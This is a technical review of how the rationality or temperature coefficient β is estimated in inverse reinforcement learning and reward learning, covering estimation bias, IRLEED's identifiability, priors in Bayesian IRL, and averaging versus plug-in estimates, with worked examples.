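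Chardon and colleagues show that, with normally distributed features and β above about 2.7, a finite estimate is likely once the number of choices exceeds a constant times βd, and unlikely below a smaller constant times βd. For some other feature distributions, the number needed can grow exponentially with β, because errors can become exponentially rare. For example, if every question repeats the same contrast at a log-odds of 5, the person errs about once in 150 questions, and until an error occurs the data place no upper limit on β.

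### Inflated estimates

Finite estimates of β also tend to be too high. Errors at right angles to u make û longer whichever way they point, just as a walker who drifts sideways ends up further from the start. If û is correct on average, then

average of β̂ ≈ β + (trace Σ − θᵀΣθ)/(2β)

where the trace is the sum of the variances of all the fitted weights. For the driver, the excess is only (0.105 − 0.053)/3 = 0.017. But suppose the analyst adds 18 features that the driver does not care about and asks 100 questions on each. Every extra weight has a variance of 0.04, so the excess rises to about 0.26. That is larger than the standard error of β̂, which remains 0.23.

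The formula assumes that the fitted weights are right on average, but with many features they are not. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 observations with 800 features and found that the fitted weights were centred on 1.5 times the true ones. The weights were also noisier than standard theory predicts, with a standard deviation of 4.75 instead of 2.66 for features that had no effect. As a result, the fitted model predicted many probabilities near 0 or 1 where the true ones were moderate.

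Their theory gives both the inflation of the weights and the scatter around it, which together determine the length of û. For a true β of 2.24, with features scaled to a variance of one, this implies:

| Observations per feature | Inflation of the average weight | Overestimate of β | Overestimate predicted by the formula above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 26% | 7% |
| 5 | 50% | 77% | 14% |

If the anchor is a money feature, β is a single fitted weight, so errors in the other weights do not increase it. With many features, β would still be 17% or 50% too high on average. Ratios between weights are less affected, because the inflation multiplies all the weights by the same factor.

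### Remedies

A researcher who is still collecting data can ask questions hard enough that the person sometimes errs, and can drop features that are unlikely to matter. With few features and plenty of data, subtracting the estimated excess is usually enough.

Kuchelmeister and van de Geer keep the estimate finite by limiting the length of û to a chosen maximum, which can be very large. They prefer this to a ridge penalty on squared weights, which pulls the estimate towards zero even when it would be finite without the penalty. If the choices are separable, however, û reaches the limit, so β equals the maximum the analyst chose. A prior also keeps the estimate finite.

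Sur and Candès correct for inflation by using the boundary between finite and infinite estimates. Their ProbeFrontier method fits random subsets of the data to find how small a subset must be before the estimates usually become infinite. They use their theory to convert that size into an estimate of the signal strength, which is β if the weights have length one and the features are independent with a variance of one. From this estimate, they calculate how much to shrink the fitted weights.

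*Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) notes that the correction does not apply where the estimate is infinite. *Phase Transition Unbiased Estimation in High Dimensional Settings* (2019) offers an alternative based on simulation. The method computes a convenient but possibly biased initial estimate, then looks for parameter values whose simulated data give the same initial estimate. The paper develops versions for logistic regression that also handle separation.

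Another option is to estimate the direction of θ from half of the choices and β from the other half. This removes most of the upward bias, but the estimate of β then tends to be too low, because the model treats errors in the estimated direction as noise in the person's choices.

### IRLEED

IRLEED, introduced in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025), is the best-developed attempt to fit β by gradient ascent for several demonstrators. Standard IRL treats all demonstrations as the work of one expert, so it learns a policy that performs only as well as the average demonstrator. In IRLEED, demonstrator i perceives the true reward weights θ as θ + ε_i, where ε_i is a personal bias, and acts on the perceived weights with a personal coefficient β_i. The model is entropy-regularized, and setting every ε_i to 0 and every β_i to 1 recovers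 standard IRL.

Let d_i be the feature totals in demonstrator i's data minus those the model expects from that demonstrator. The three gradients are

- ∇_θ L = Σ β_i d_i
- ∇_ε_i L = β_i d_i
- ∂L/∂β_i = (θ + ε_i)·d_i

Each demonstrator's bias ε_i moves to match that demonstrator's behaviour. The shared reward θ moves to match everyone's behaviour, with more weight on demonstrators who have a higher β_i. The coefficient β_i rises if the demonstrator's estimated perceived reward for the demonstrations is higher than the model predicts, and falls if it is lower.

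#### Why the true reward is not the only maximizer

Beliaev and Pedarsani state that the true θ maximizes the likelihood, and add that it is not the unique maximizer. In fact, every θ is a maximizer. The likelihood depends only on the products

u_i = β_i(θ + ε_i)

For any θ and any positive β_i, setting ε_i = u_i/β_i − θ gives the same u_i. Take the two drivers with scaled weights (1.2, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.3). These three explanations fit equally well:

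| Shared reward θ | β₁, β₂ | Bias ε₁ | Bias ε₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1.5, 0.5 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 0) | 1, 1 | (1.2, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.3) |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | 1, 1 | (2.0, 1.5) | (1.2, 0.9) |

In the last row, the "true" reward is the opposite of what both drivers want. With N demonstrators and d features, the data determine Nd numbers but the model has Nd + N + d unknowns, so fixing the length of θ is far from enough. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the likelihood does not rule out a shared reward of zero with a separate bias for each demonstrator, and that they cannot guarantee recovery of the true reward.

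Something other than the likelihood must therefore separate θ, ε_i and β_i. Their main remedy is a penalty on the squared size of the biases, which expresses the assumption that everyone's reward is close to the shared one. By itself, this leaves the scale open. Doubling every β_i and halving θ and every ε_i keeps the fit the same and cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the penalty favours ever larger coefficients. (The general version of IRLEED also penalizes β_i times the perceived reward, but that product is the same for every split.)

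Fixing the length of θ at one and adding a small penalty on the biases would usually make the estimate unique. The shared reward would then point in the direction closest to all the demonstrators' directions, and ε_i would be the smallest bias that explains how demonstrator i departs from it. A demonstrator who differs from the others only in caring more would still get a higher β_i.

The training procedure also affects the split. Because ∇_θ L is the sum of the gradients for the biases, θ changes in proportion to the sum of the biases. Suppose that θ and the biases start at zero, every β_i stays at 1, and there is no penalty. For the two drivers, equal learning rates then give θ = (0.53, 0.40). If the biases learn at a tenth of the rate, θ is (0.76, 0.57), close to the average of the drivers' scaled weights. The fit is perfect in both cases. In the experiments with neural networks, the bias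 networks learned at a tenth of the main network's rate. In the simplest experiment, the algorithm ran only two rounds, each of which trained θ until it converged and then updated the biases and coefficients.

#### Experiments

The simplest experiment used a grid world with five simulated demonstrators, who each gave 40 trajectories. Beliaev and Pedarsani tested 121 combinations of bias spread and average β_i, 100 times each. On average, IRLEED's policies performed 30.3% better than those from standard IRL. The advantage was largest when the demonstrators had large biases and high coefficients, so most of it probably came from modelling the biases. They also compared the recovered rewards in one case, where the demonstrators visited one corner too often. Standard IRL overestimated the reward there, but IRLEED did not.

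They then tested two control tasks, balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft, with three simulated demonstrators in each data set and 30 repetitions. One baseline was IQ, the IRL algorithm on which they built IRLEED. The other was ILEED, an earlier method that estimates expertise but has no reward bias and ignores how actions affect later states. The landing results below, for learning from recorded data alone, are returns relative to the best demonstrator:

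| Demonstrators' β_i | Demonstrators' biases | ILEED | IQ | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Large | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Low | None | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| High | Large | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| High | None | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator whenever the data were flawed, but not when they were clean. In a simulated hopping task, it beat IQ on a mixture of data from an expert, a partly trained policy and a barely trained one, but did worse than training on the expert's data alone.

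These scores measure how well the learned policies perform, not whether the fitted β_i are correct. A method can improve a policy by giving less weight to unhelpful data, whatever made the data unhelpful. For example, the experiment with two Atari games combined recordings of a simulated expert and skilled human players, and IRLEED scored 910 on Space Invaders and 9,336 on Qbert, against 755 and 8,182 for IQ. The human players had higher average scores than the simulated expert in both games. But their recordings came from web browsers and differed in colour and frame rate from the simulator, and all three methods did badly when trained on them alone. If the model assigned the humans a low β_i, that value would reflect the recording format and not how well they played.

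## Which priors are placed on the coefficient, and what do they do?

A prior on β keeps its estimate finite even when a person makes no mistakes. A prior on the size of the reward can serve as a weak substitute for an anchor. Bayesian IRL originally had no prior on β.

### Confidence as a given constant

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir infer a posterior over reward functions rather than a single best one, because quite different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Their demonstrator follows the optimal version of the Boltzmann model. They write β as α and describe it as the degree of confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities should also be conditioned on α, but say it is simpler to treat α as just a parameter, so the user has to supply its value.

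"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" puts its priors on the reward. It suggests a uniform prior between −R_max and R_max when nothing is known about the reward, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior when most states have negligible rewards, and a Beta prior with peaks at both ends when a few states are goals.

With β fixed, the width of a Gaussian prior on the reward matters only through its product with β. Halving β and doubling the width gives the same model in different units. For example, *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) sets β to 3 by default and gives each state of a small gridworld a reward with a prior standard deviation of 10. For a one-step choice between two states, the log-odds then have a standard deviation of about 42, and the prior probability that the demonstrator errs more than 5% of the time is only 6%.

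Ramachandran and Amir overlook this link when they prove that their sampler is fast. Their proof requires R_max to shrink in proportion to one over the number of states, and they argue that this is harmless because the rewards can be scaled up afterwards. Scaling the rewards doesn't change the optimal policy, but a small R_max limits the behaviour that the model can fit. With 100 states, R_max = 0.01, α = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the log-odds between two actions cannot exceed 0.2, so the model can't represent anyone who picks the better of two actions more than 55% of the time. Raising α would fix this, but their bound on the running time grows exponentially with α.

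Their posterior also treats the denominator of the Boltzmann formula as a constant, although it depends on the reward. This leaves exp(β ΣQ), which grows without limit as β increases whenever the Q-values have a positive sum, so it can't be used to estimate β. Later papers restore the denominator but mostly keep β fixed. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a fixed confidence parameter and a uniform prior on the reward, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still places a prior only on the reward.

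Fixing the coefficient at a poorly chosen value can seriously distort the results. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used Bayesian IRL to bound how much worse a policy might be than the best one under the demonstrator's unknown reward. They note that earlier work used coefficients between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators. Their own simulated demonstrator, tested in 200 random gridworlds, took a random action 20% of the time. Coefficients above 1 and up to 10 gave bounds that were nearly always valid and tighter than a simple worst-case bound. At 50, the bounds were often too low because the demonstrator's random actions were counted as evidence about the reward. Brown and Niekum also required the absolute values of the reward weights to sum to one, so smaller weights could not offset a large coefficient. They left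 tuning the coefficient to future work.

A large constant can also make the likelihood ratio between two candidate rewards so extreme that the reward prior hardly affects the sampler's choice between them. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) reports this problem and addresses it by raising the likelihood ratio, but not the prior ratio, to a power below one.

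### Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis

In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) gave β a separate Gamma(1,1) prior, which is an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. They gave each state's reward an independent Beta(1,1) prior, which is uniform between 0 and 1.

They drew from the joint posterior with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which moves between parameter values so that it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step

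1. draws a reward function and a β from their priors;
2. solves for that reward's optimal Q-values, which together with β give a Boltzmann policy;
3. computes p̃, the probability of the demonstrated actions under this policy;
4. moves to the new pair with probability min(1, p̃/p), where p is the same quantity for the current pair, and otherwise stays put.

Ten thousand samples were found sufficient, with 2,000 steps discarded as warm-up. A second sampler also infers the rewards the demonstrator received and uses them to update the distribution over reward functions.

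#### The printed acceptance rule

Unlike step 4 above, the published algorithm divides p̃ by the prior density of the proposed reward and β before comparing it with the current value. Metropolis–Hastings divides the posterior, which already contains the prior as a factor, by the density that generates the proposals. When proposals come from the prior, the prior cancels and only the likelihood is left. Dividing the likelihood by the prior as well makes the algorithm sample as if the prior were flat.

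This makes no difference to the rewards, whose prior is flat, but the prior density of β is e^(−β). If β = 8 and β = 1 explain the actions equally well, the printed rule favours 8 by a factor of e⁷, or about 1,100. When some reward makes every observed action optimal, a flat prior on β gives an improper posterior, because the likelihood never falls as β grows. The proposals would still keep β finite in practice, since the largest of 10,000 draws from Gamma(1,1) is typically about 10.

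An earlier anonymous draft of *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* correctly compares only the likelihoods, although it has "max" where there should be "min". The experiments may therefore have used the right rule.

#### What the experiments measured

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested their samplers on two kinds of simulated environment. In one, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states. The other consisted of random mazes in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. Every demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy. The score was the value lost relative to the optimal policy under the demonstrator's true reward, summed over states and averaged over 100 runs.

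The policies learned by the main sampler beat the demonstrator in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. The second sampler was less consistent. Three earlier methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average: a linear-programming method, a game-theoretic one called MWAL, and Ramachandran and Amir's. (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis blame the last result on a restrictive prior, but they also ran that method without the Boltzmann denominator, which may have hurt it.)

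These results are good evidence that the method learns useful rewards, but they provide little evidence about whether it estimates β accurately. The learned policies always take the action with the highest estimated value, so they avoid the demonstrator's random mistakes whenever the actions are ranked correctly. An estimate of β that is ten times too high, with rewards ten times too small, gives the same policy and the same score. The experiments varied the demonstrator's true β but did not compare it with the sampled values.

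### Several tasks, and a prior on optimality

*Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) extends the model to many demonstrations, each with its own reward and its own β. All the coefficients come from one gamma distribution whose parameters are also unknown, so the estimate of β for a short demonstration depends more on the other demonstrations.

The rewards now have a Dirichlet prior, so they sum to one across states. The paper says this has the advantage of clearly separating the reward from β. But rewards that sum to one can still move closer together while β grows, as shown earlier, so the constraint does not fix their scale. Any separation comes from how the Dirichlet prior distributes probability among the possible rewards.

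The paper also offers a model without β. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf consider the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify", and find it more natural to state how close to optimal a demonstrator is likely to be. They place a prior on ε, the most value that the demonstrator's policy loses in any state compared with an optimal policy. The method samples policies that could have produced the observed actions. For each policy and each value of ε, it finds the candidate rewards under which the policy loses less than ε, and spreads probability over them. Averaging over policies and ε gives the posterior on the reward.

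This avoids assuming a specific formula for mistakes, but the scale ambiguity remains because ε is measured in units of reward. The driver who takes the more scenic route 76.9% of the time gives up, on average, 23.1% of the difference in reward between the routes. This loss is 0.18 if the difference is 0.8 and 0.92 if it is 4. A prior that favours small ε therefore also favours small differences in reward. In the extreme case of a completely flat reward, every policy is optimal.

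In a five-state task with long demonstrations, the optimality method consistently beat a learner that imitated the demonstrator, while the Boltzmann model converged slowly. Much of this gap is computational, because the optimality method samples policies that already fit the data, while the Boltzmann sampler draws from the prior. In another experiment, demonstrators with β between 2 and 8 gave one 50-step demonstration for each of 20 random tasks. The multitask Boltzmann model lost less value than the single-task model, which itself beat the demonstrators. The multitask model's advantage grew with the number of tasks. The score was again the value the policies lost, so the experiment did not test whether the shared gamma distribution recovered the coefficients.

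### Behaviour near zero and in the upper tail

Priors on β differ mainly in how they treat nearly random and nearly perfect choosers. Suppose the scale of the reward is known, and each question offers two options that differ by exactly one unit. One person picks the better option in all 10 of 10 questions, and another does so in 50 of 100. Their maximum-likelihood estimates are infinity and zero. The table gives the posterior medians under four priors:

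| Prior | Prior chance that β exceeds 10 | Median β after 10 of 10 | Median β after 50 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(1,1) | 0.005% | 2.5 | 0.12 |
| Log-normal with median 2 (standard deviation of log β is 1) | 5% | 4.4 | 0.25 |
| Uniform from 0 to 20 | 50% | 11.4 | 0.14 |
| Half-normal on τ = 1/β, scale 0.05 | 95% | 30 | 2.2 |

The log-normal row is the prior in *The Missing Coefficients* (2026). The last row is from *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026), which infers what language models value from their play in games about shared resources. Each paper uses its own units of reward, so the table compares the shapes of the priors, not the quality of the papers' estimates.

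Ten perfect answers make a small β unlikely, but they are almost equally likely under every value above about 5, so the estimate depends on the prior's upper tail. The gamma prior falls off exponentially, which keeps the estimate low, while the log-normal's heavier tail allows higher estimates. With the uniform prior, the posterior median is a little above the middle of the allowed range, so raising the upper limit from 20 to 40 would nearly double the median.

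The gamma prior has its highest density at zero, so it allows for random choice. A log-normal density falls to zero there, but 100 answers are enough to overcome it. The half-normal prior on temperature, however, gives almost no probability to the very large τ that corresponds to a β near zero. After 100 answers that look like coin flips, the posterior median of β is still 2.2, a value at which the person should have been right 90% of the time. Abels and colleagues' model can also explain such answers by random lapses, a tendency to repeat the previous action, short-sighted planning and discounting, so its β covers only the remaining inconsistency.

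A researcher can also restrict β to a grid of possible values. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) does this to model how people learn what others value. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood at each grid point, and the result becomes the prior for the next choice. A grid is easy to compute, but values outside it have zero probability however well they fit the data. Evenly spaced points are not a neutral choice, because the prior depends on whether they are evenly spaced in β or in τ = 1/β. A uniform prior on β between 0 and 20 gives a 95% chance that β exceeds 1, while a uniform prior on τ over the same range gives a 5% chance.

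### A prior on the reward as a soft anchor

When the scale of the reward is unknown, the prior has more to do. Let p(β) be the prior on the coefficient and p_θ the prior density of the d reward weights, and suppose the two are independent. Rewriting the posterior in terms of β and the scaled weights u = βθ gives

p(β, u | data) ∝ L(u) · p(β) · p_θ(u/β) / β^d

The likelihood L depends only on u = βθ, so for any given u, the posterior distribution of β is proportional to p(β) p_θ(u/β) / β^d, which does not depend on the data. Unlimited choices would determine u, but along the ridge where βθ equals that value, the posterior would still match the prior.

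The driver's scaled weights are (1.2, 0.9). The next table gives what remains unknown about the driver's β after unlimited choices, under different assumptions about the reward weights:

| Assumption about the weights | Prior on β | β after unlimited choices |
|---|---|---|
| Length exactly one | any that allows 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Each between 0 and 1 | none | at least 1.2 |
| Each uniform between 0 and 1 | Gamma(1,1) | median 1.5, 95% interval 1.2 to 3.3 |
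| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | Gamma(1,1) | median 1.1, 95% interval 0.5 to 3.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 2 | Gamma(1,1) | median 0.7, 95% interval 0.3 to 2.2 |

An exact constraint on the scale of the reward weights determines β. A bounded range for that scale gives only a lower limit on β, because small weights with a large β remain possible. A prior without limits excludes no split between β and the weights, but makes some more plausible than others. It gives β a proper distribution, whose width never shrinks to zero as choices accumulate.

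Some priors impose an exact constraint. A Dirichlet prior on feature weights, like the one Abels and colleagues place on preferences, makes the weights sum to one. As shown earlier, this constraint fixes the driver's β at 2.1, whatever the shape of the prior.

A prior that only loosely constrains each weight can still give a narrow posterior for β when there are many weights. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation σ on d independent weights, the posterior for β concentrates near ‖u‖/(σ√d), with a relative uncertainty of about 1/√(2d). For 200 weights that is 5%. This precision comes from assuming that the typical size of a weight is known, which tightly constrains the length of a vector of 200 independent weights.

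The same holds for Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's uniform prior on state rewards. With many states, at least one reward is almost certainly near 0 and another near 1, so β must be close to the range of the scaled rewards. Their simulated rewards came from the same family of distributions as the prior, so the scale it favors may have been roughly correct. A real demonstrator's rewards need not come from that family.

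### Checking whether β comes from the data

A simple check is to plot the posterior for β over its prior. If they coincide, the choices added no information about β. If they differ, the result is harder to interpret. In the example with a standard deviation of 1, the 95% interval for β narrows from 0.03–3.7 under the prior to 0.5–3.0 under the posterior, although the choices alone fit every positive β equally well. The interval narrowed because the data determined the length of u, and β could be inferred from that length using the assumed size of the weights.

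The analyst should therefore also refit the model with a reward prior twice as wide. If β falls by about half, the prior was setting the scale. β falls by exactly half when p(β) is proportional to 1/β. In the table it falls by about 40%, because the gamma prior favours small β less strongly than 1/β does. If the reward contains a real anchor, such as a price with a known weight, widening the prior barely affects β once there are enough choices.

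Changing the prior on β itself is also informative, but the estimate may move only because there are too few choices, as with the ten perfect answers. Simulating larger data sets from the fitted model can show whether the problem is too few choices or a missing anchor. As choices are added, the interval for β keeps shrinking if there is an anchor, but otherwise stops at the width that the priors imply. Neither of the 2011 papers reports a posterior for β, so their published results do not allow even the first comparison.

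## Should the coefficient be averaged over or set to its best estimate?

Given a likelihood and a prior for β, the options below give nearly the same results when there are many observed choices and an anchor. When there are few choices, the options can differ in how strongly they show the data favouring one reward over another, and averaging over β is usually safer if the prior is reasonable. The riskiest option is to look for the single most probable combination of β and many reward weights.

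### Four options

1. A plug-in estimate sets β to one value, often the maximum-likelihood value, and infers the reward as if β were known.
2. The joint posterior mode is the pair of β and reward with the highest posterior density.
3. The marginal mode averages over β first, then picks the reward with the highest posterior density.
4. Full marginalizing also averages over β, but keeps the whole distribution over rewards.

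If the priors on the reward R and on β are independent, options 3 and 4 both use

p(R | data) ∝ p(R) ∫ L(R, β) p(β) dβ

where L(R, β) is the likelihood. This gives the same result as finding the posterior for the reward at each β and averaging these posteriors, with more weight on values of β that the data support.

### Eight choices and two candidate rewards

Suppose a person answers eight questions, and the analyst considers two possible rewards, A and B, equally likely beforehand. Under either reward, one option in each question is better by exactly one unit. The person picked the better option seven times according to A and six times according to B. With p = σ(β), the likelihoods are p⁷(1 − p) for A and p⁶(1 − p)² for B, so the odds in favour of A are

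p/(1 − p) = exp(β)

A explains one more choice than B, and β determines how much that choice counts.

| Treatment of β | Probability of A |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 95% |
| Fixed at ln 7 = 1.95, the best fit under A | 87.5% |
| Averaged over 0.5 and 3, with equal prior weight | 83% |
| Each reward uses its own best β | 81.5% |

At β = 3, the person should make about one mistake in 21 choices, so the second mistake under B counts heavily against B. Setting β to ln 7 matches the one mistake in eight that A implies, but it still puts B at a disadvantage, because B fits best at β = ln 3 = 1.10.

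Averaging lets each reward draw on whichever β explains the choices better. The likelihoods, in thousandths, are:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward A | 13.67 | 33.75 | 47.42 |
| Reward B | 8.29 | 1.68 | 9.97 |

A's share of the total is 47.42/57.39, or 83%. B is nearly five times as likely at β = 0.5 as at β = 3, so the average includes the possibility that B is right and the person is careless, which fixing β at 3 excludes.

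The average depends on the prior. The probability of A is 86% under a uniform prior on β from 0 to 20 and 75% under the Gamma(1,1) prior, because the Gamma prior puts more weight on small values of β.

The last row of the first table uses the profile likelihood, the highest likelihood each reward can reach at any β. Loredo (2010), in *Marginalization vs. Profiling*, explains that the averaged likelihood is roughly the profile likelihood times the prior density at the best β times the width of the range of β that fits well. In the example, A's best likelihood is 4.4 times B's, and A fits over a range of β about 1.3 times as wide. Under the uniform prior, the odds favoring A are therefore about 5.8 to 1, a probability of 85%, close to the exact 86%.

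### Why the joint mode changes when β becomes log β

The maximum-likelihood estimate does not depend on whether the analyst works with β or log β. As *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) explains, both describe the same model, so the likelihood is the same. The peak of a posterior density does depend on this choice, because a density measures probability per unit of the parameter. A small step in log β covers a range of β proportional to β, so the density of log β is the density of β multiplied by β. For the temperature τ = 1/β, the factor is β².

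With the eight choices and the uniform prior from 0 to 20, the joint mode always picks reward A, but with a different β:

| Parameter | Value of β at the joint mode | Probability of A if the analyst plugs it in |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.95 | 87.5% |
| log β | 2.51 | 92.5% |
| τ = 1/β | 3.08 | 95.6% |

Every row has the same data and prior beliefs. *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?* (2023) also uses the reciprocal of a parameter as an example, and warns that such a change of parameter can dramatically alter a model's predictions.

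The posterior mean and mode both depend on how the coefficient is parameterized, but the posterior median does not. If A is the true reward, the median β is 2.27 whichever parameter the analyst uses. However, the median does not extend easily to several parameters at once (*On Reparameterization Invariant Bayesian Point Estimates and Credible Regions*, 2021).

The problem is much worse with many reward weights and no anchor. Suppose there are 200 weights with independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1, and β has the Gamma(1,1) prior. Unlimited choices have determined the scaled weights u, whose length is √200 = 14.1, as expected if β were 1. The joint mode over β and θ is at β = 5.8, with reward weights about a sixth of their typical size, while the joint mode over β and u is at β = 1.0.

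The first answer is so high because a Gaussian density peaks at zero. Shrinking all the weights and raising β to compensate therefore increases their density without changing the fit. In terms of u, the density has an extra factor of β^(−200), which cancels this advantage. *Hyperparameter Estimation in Bayesian MAP Estimation* (2019) traces the same kind of disagreement to a log-determinant term that appears in only one of the two parameterizations. Training a reward model with a penalty on squared weights and a freely adjustable temperature in effect searches for the first of these modes.

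### Why averaging over β first does not rescue the mode

Averaging over β and then maximizing over the 200 weights gives no better answer. The most probable weights are again about a sixth of their typical size, which corresponds to β = 6.2.

*Hyperparameters* (MacKay, 1996) explains this kind of failure with a simpler problem. Four objects have an unknown property, and noisy measurements of it read 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, each with a standard error of 1. The true values come from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, whose width is also unknown. One method averages over the values to find the best width, then uses that width to estimate the values. The other averages over the width, then finds the most probable values. Both estimate the first object at 2.8, with an error bar of 0.9.

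MacKay then adds four objects that nobody has measured. They carry no information, and the first method's estimates do not change. But the second method's estimate for the first object falls to 0.04, with an error bar of only 0.11. The density has a very high peak near zero, which is so narrow that it contains almost none of the probability. The density of a high-dimensional Gaussian is likewise highest at the centre, although nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell far from it.

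MacKay therefore recommends integrating over as many variables as possible and maximizing only over the few that remain. For reward learning, this means averaging over the reward weights to get a likelihood for β alone, then setting β to the value that maximizes that likelihood. This method, called empirical Bayes, gives β = 1.0 in the 200-weight example. In the eight-choice example, it gives β = ln 6 and a probability of 86% for A.

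Empirical Bayes uses the data twice, first to choose a value for β and then to compute the posterior as if that value were known. *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) calls this a genuine criticism of the method. When the data leave β uncertain, the resulting posterior understates the uncertainty in the reward.

### When the methods converge

Cousins and Wasserman (2024) explain in *PHYSTAT Informal Review* that profiling and averaging give the same answers in large samples for regular models with a fixed number of parameters. The posterior for β becomes so narrow that averaging over it is almost the same as plugging in its centre.

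Suppose the person answers 80 questions instead of eight, and A explains 70 of the choices and B 69. The odds for A are still exp(β), but the data now say much more about β:

| Treatment of β | A after 8 choices | A after 80 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit under A | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Averaged, uniform prior from 0 to 20 | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Averaged, Gamma(1,1) prior | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Averaged over 0.5 and 3 only | 82.6% | 95.2% |

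The first three rows converge. In the last row, the average settles on β = 3, which fits better than 0.5 but is still wrong. Averaging over a coarse grid can therefore become overconfident as data accumulate.

Similar results hold when the plugged-in quantity is a parameter of the prior. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo, 2012) gives conditions under which the plug-in posterior and the fully Bayesian posterior merge. *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors* (Rousseau and Szabo, 2015) shows that both posteriors narrow around the truth at the same rate in a broad class of models.

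Without an anchor, the methods agree about the scaled weights u but not about the reward weights θ. Under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, the driver's β had a median of 1.1 and a 95% interval from 0.5 to 3.0, even after unlimited choices. Setting β to 1.1 gives θ = (1.1, 0.8) with no uncertainty, while averaging over β leaves the size of θ uncertain by a factor of about six.

Convergence can also fail when the number of coefficients grows with the data, for example when every new annotator adds a new β and answers only a few questions. Cousins and Wasserman warn that profiling and averaging may both fail to be useful when there are very many such parameters.

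Particle physicists have compared the two approaches for decades, and many studies found that the choice made little difference to the results. Cousins supports computing both answers. If they agree, the analyst can be fairly confident in them. He quotes a reply in which Berger, Liseo and Wolpert, who had reviewed the averaging approach in 1999, say they would suspect the profile likelihood if the two answers were precise but quite different.

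### What the average costs to compute

Each likelihood takes a few multiplications to compute when the data are comparisons of finished trajectories or texts. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) adds up each trajectory's features once and stores the totals, which makes 200,000 sampling steps practical. With demonstrations, the likelihood depends on Q-values, so each new candidate reward requires solving a new planning problem.

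| Method | Planning problems to solve | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | One per combination of reward and β | Misses values outside or between the grid points |
| Markov chain sampling | One per proposed move | Moves slowly when β and the reward trade off |
| Variational approximation | At least one per gradient step | Understates the uncertainty |
| Laplace approximation | One per optimization step, plus the curvature | Fails when the posterior is skewed or flat |

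A grid is the simplest method, but its size grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of five weights and ten for β make a million combinations, which take 28 hours at a tenth of a second each. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) started with 3,124 weight vectors and six temperatures, then kept at most 20 of the vectors, leaving no more than 120 combinations. A grid does let the analyst solve all the planning problems in advance and reuse the solutions for every new demonstration.

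Markov chain sampling concentrates computation where the posterior is high. If each proposal takes a tenth of a second, 10,000 proposals take about 17 minutes. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) uses this method to sample a partner's reward and β together. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) saves time by starting each planning problem from the previous solution, which is usually close because proposals are small steps. If the anchor is weak, the posterior has a long, narrow ridge, and the chain moves along it faster if it samples u and β instead of θ and β.

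A variational approximation replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians. Many versions treat the model's parameters as independent, which is a poor choice here because rescaling the reward can almost exactly offset a change in β. Assuming independence would lead to far too little uncertainty about both β and the size of the reward.

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian at the peak of the posterior, whose width depends on the curvature there. It gave the 85% figure in the eight-choice example. When someone makes no mistakes, the likelihood has no peak in β, so the approximation depends entirely on the prior.

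Averaging over β often adds little computation. In the optimal version of the Boltzmann model, the Q-values do not depend on β, so the analyst can plan once for each reward and use that solution to average over 50 values of β. In the entropy-regularized version, the choice probabilities depend only on βθ, so the analyst needs to plan again only when that product changes.

### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

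In September 2026, *The Missing Coefficients* introduced Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), which averages over the temperature to personalize language models. A developer trains a library of expert models, each specializing in one reward, such as factual accuracy or brevity. The personalized model is a weighted average of the experts' parameters, with weights that BPM infers from a user's choices between pairs of outputs.

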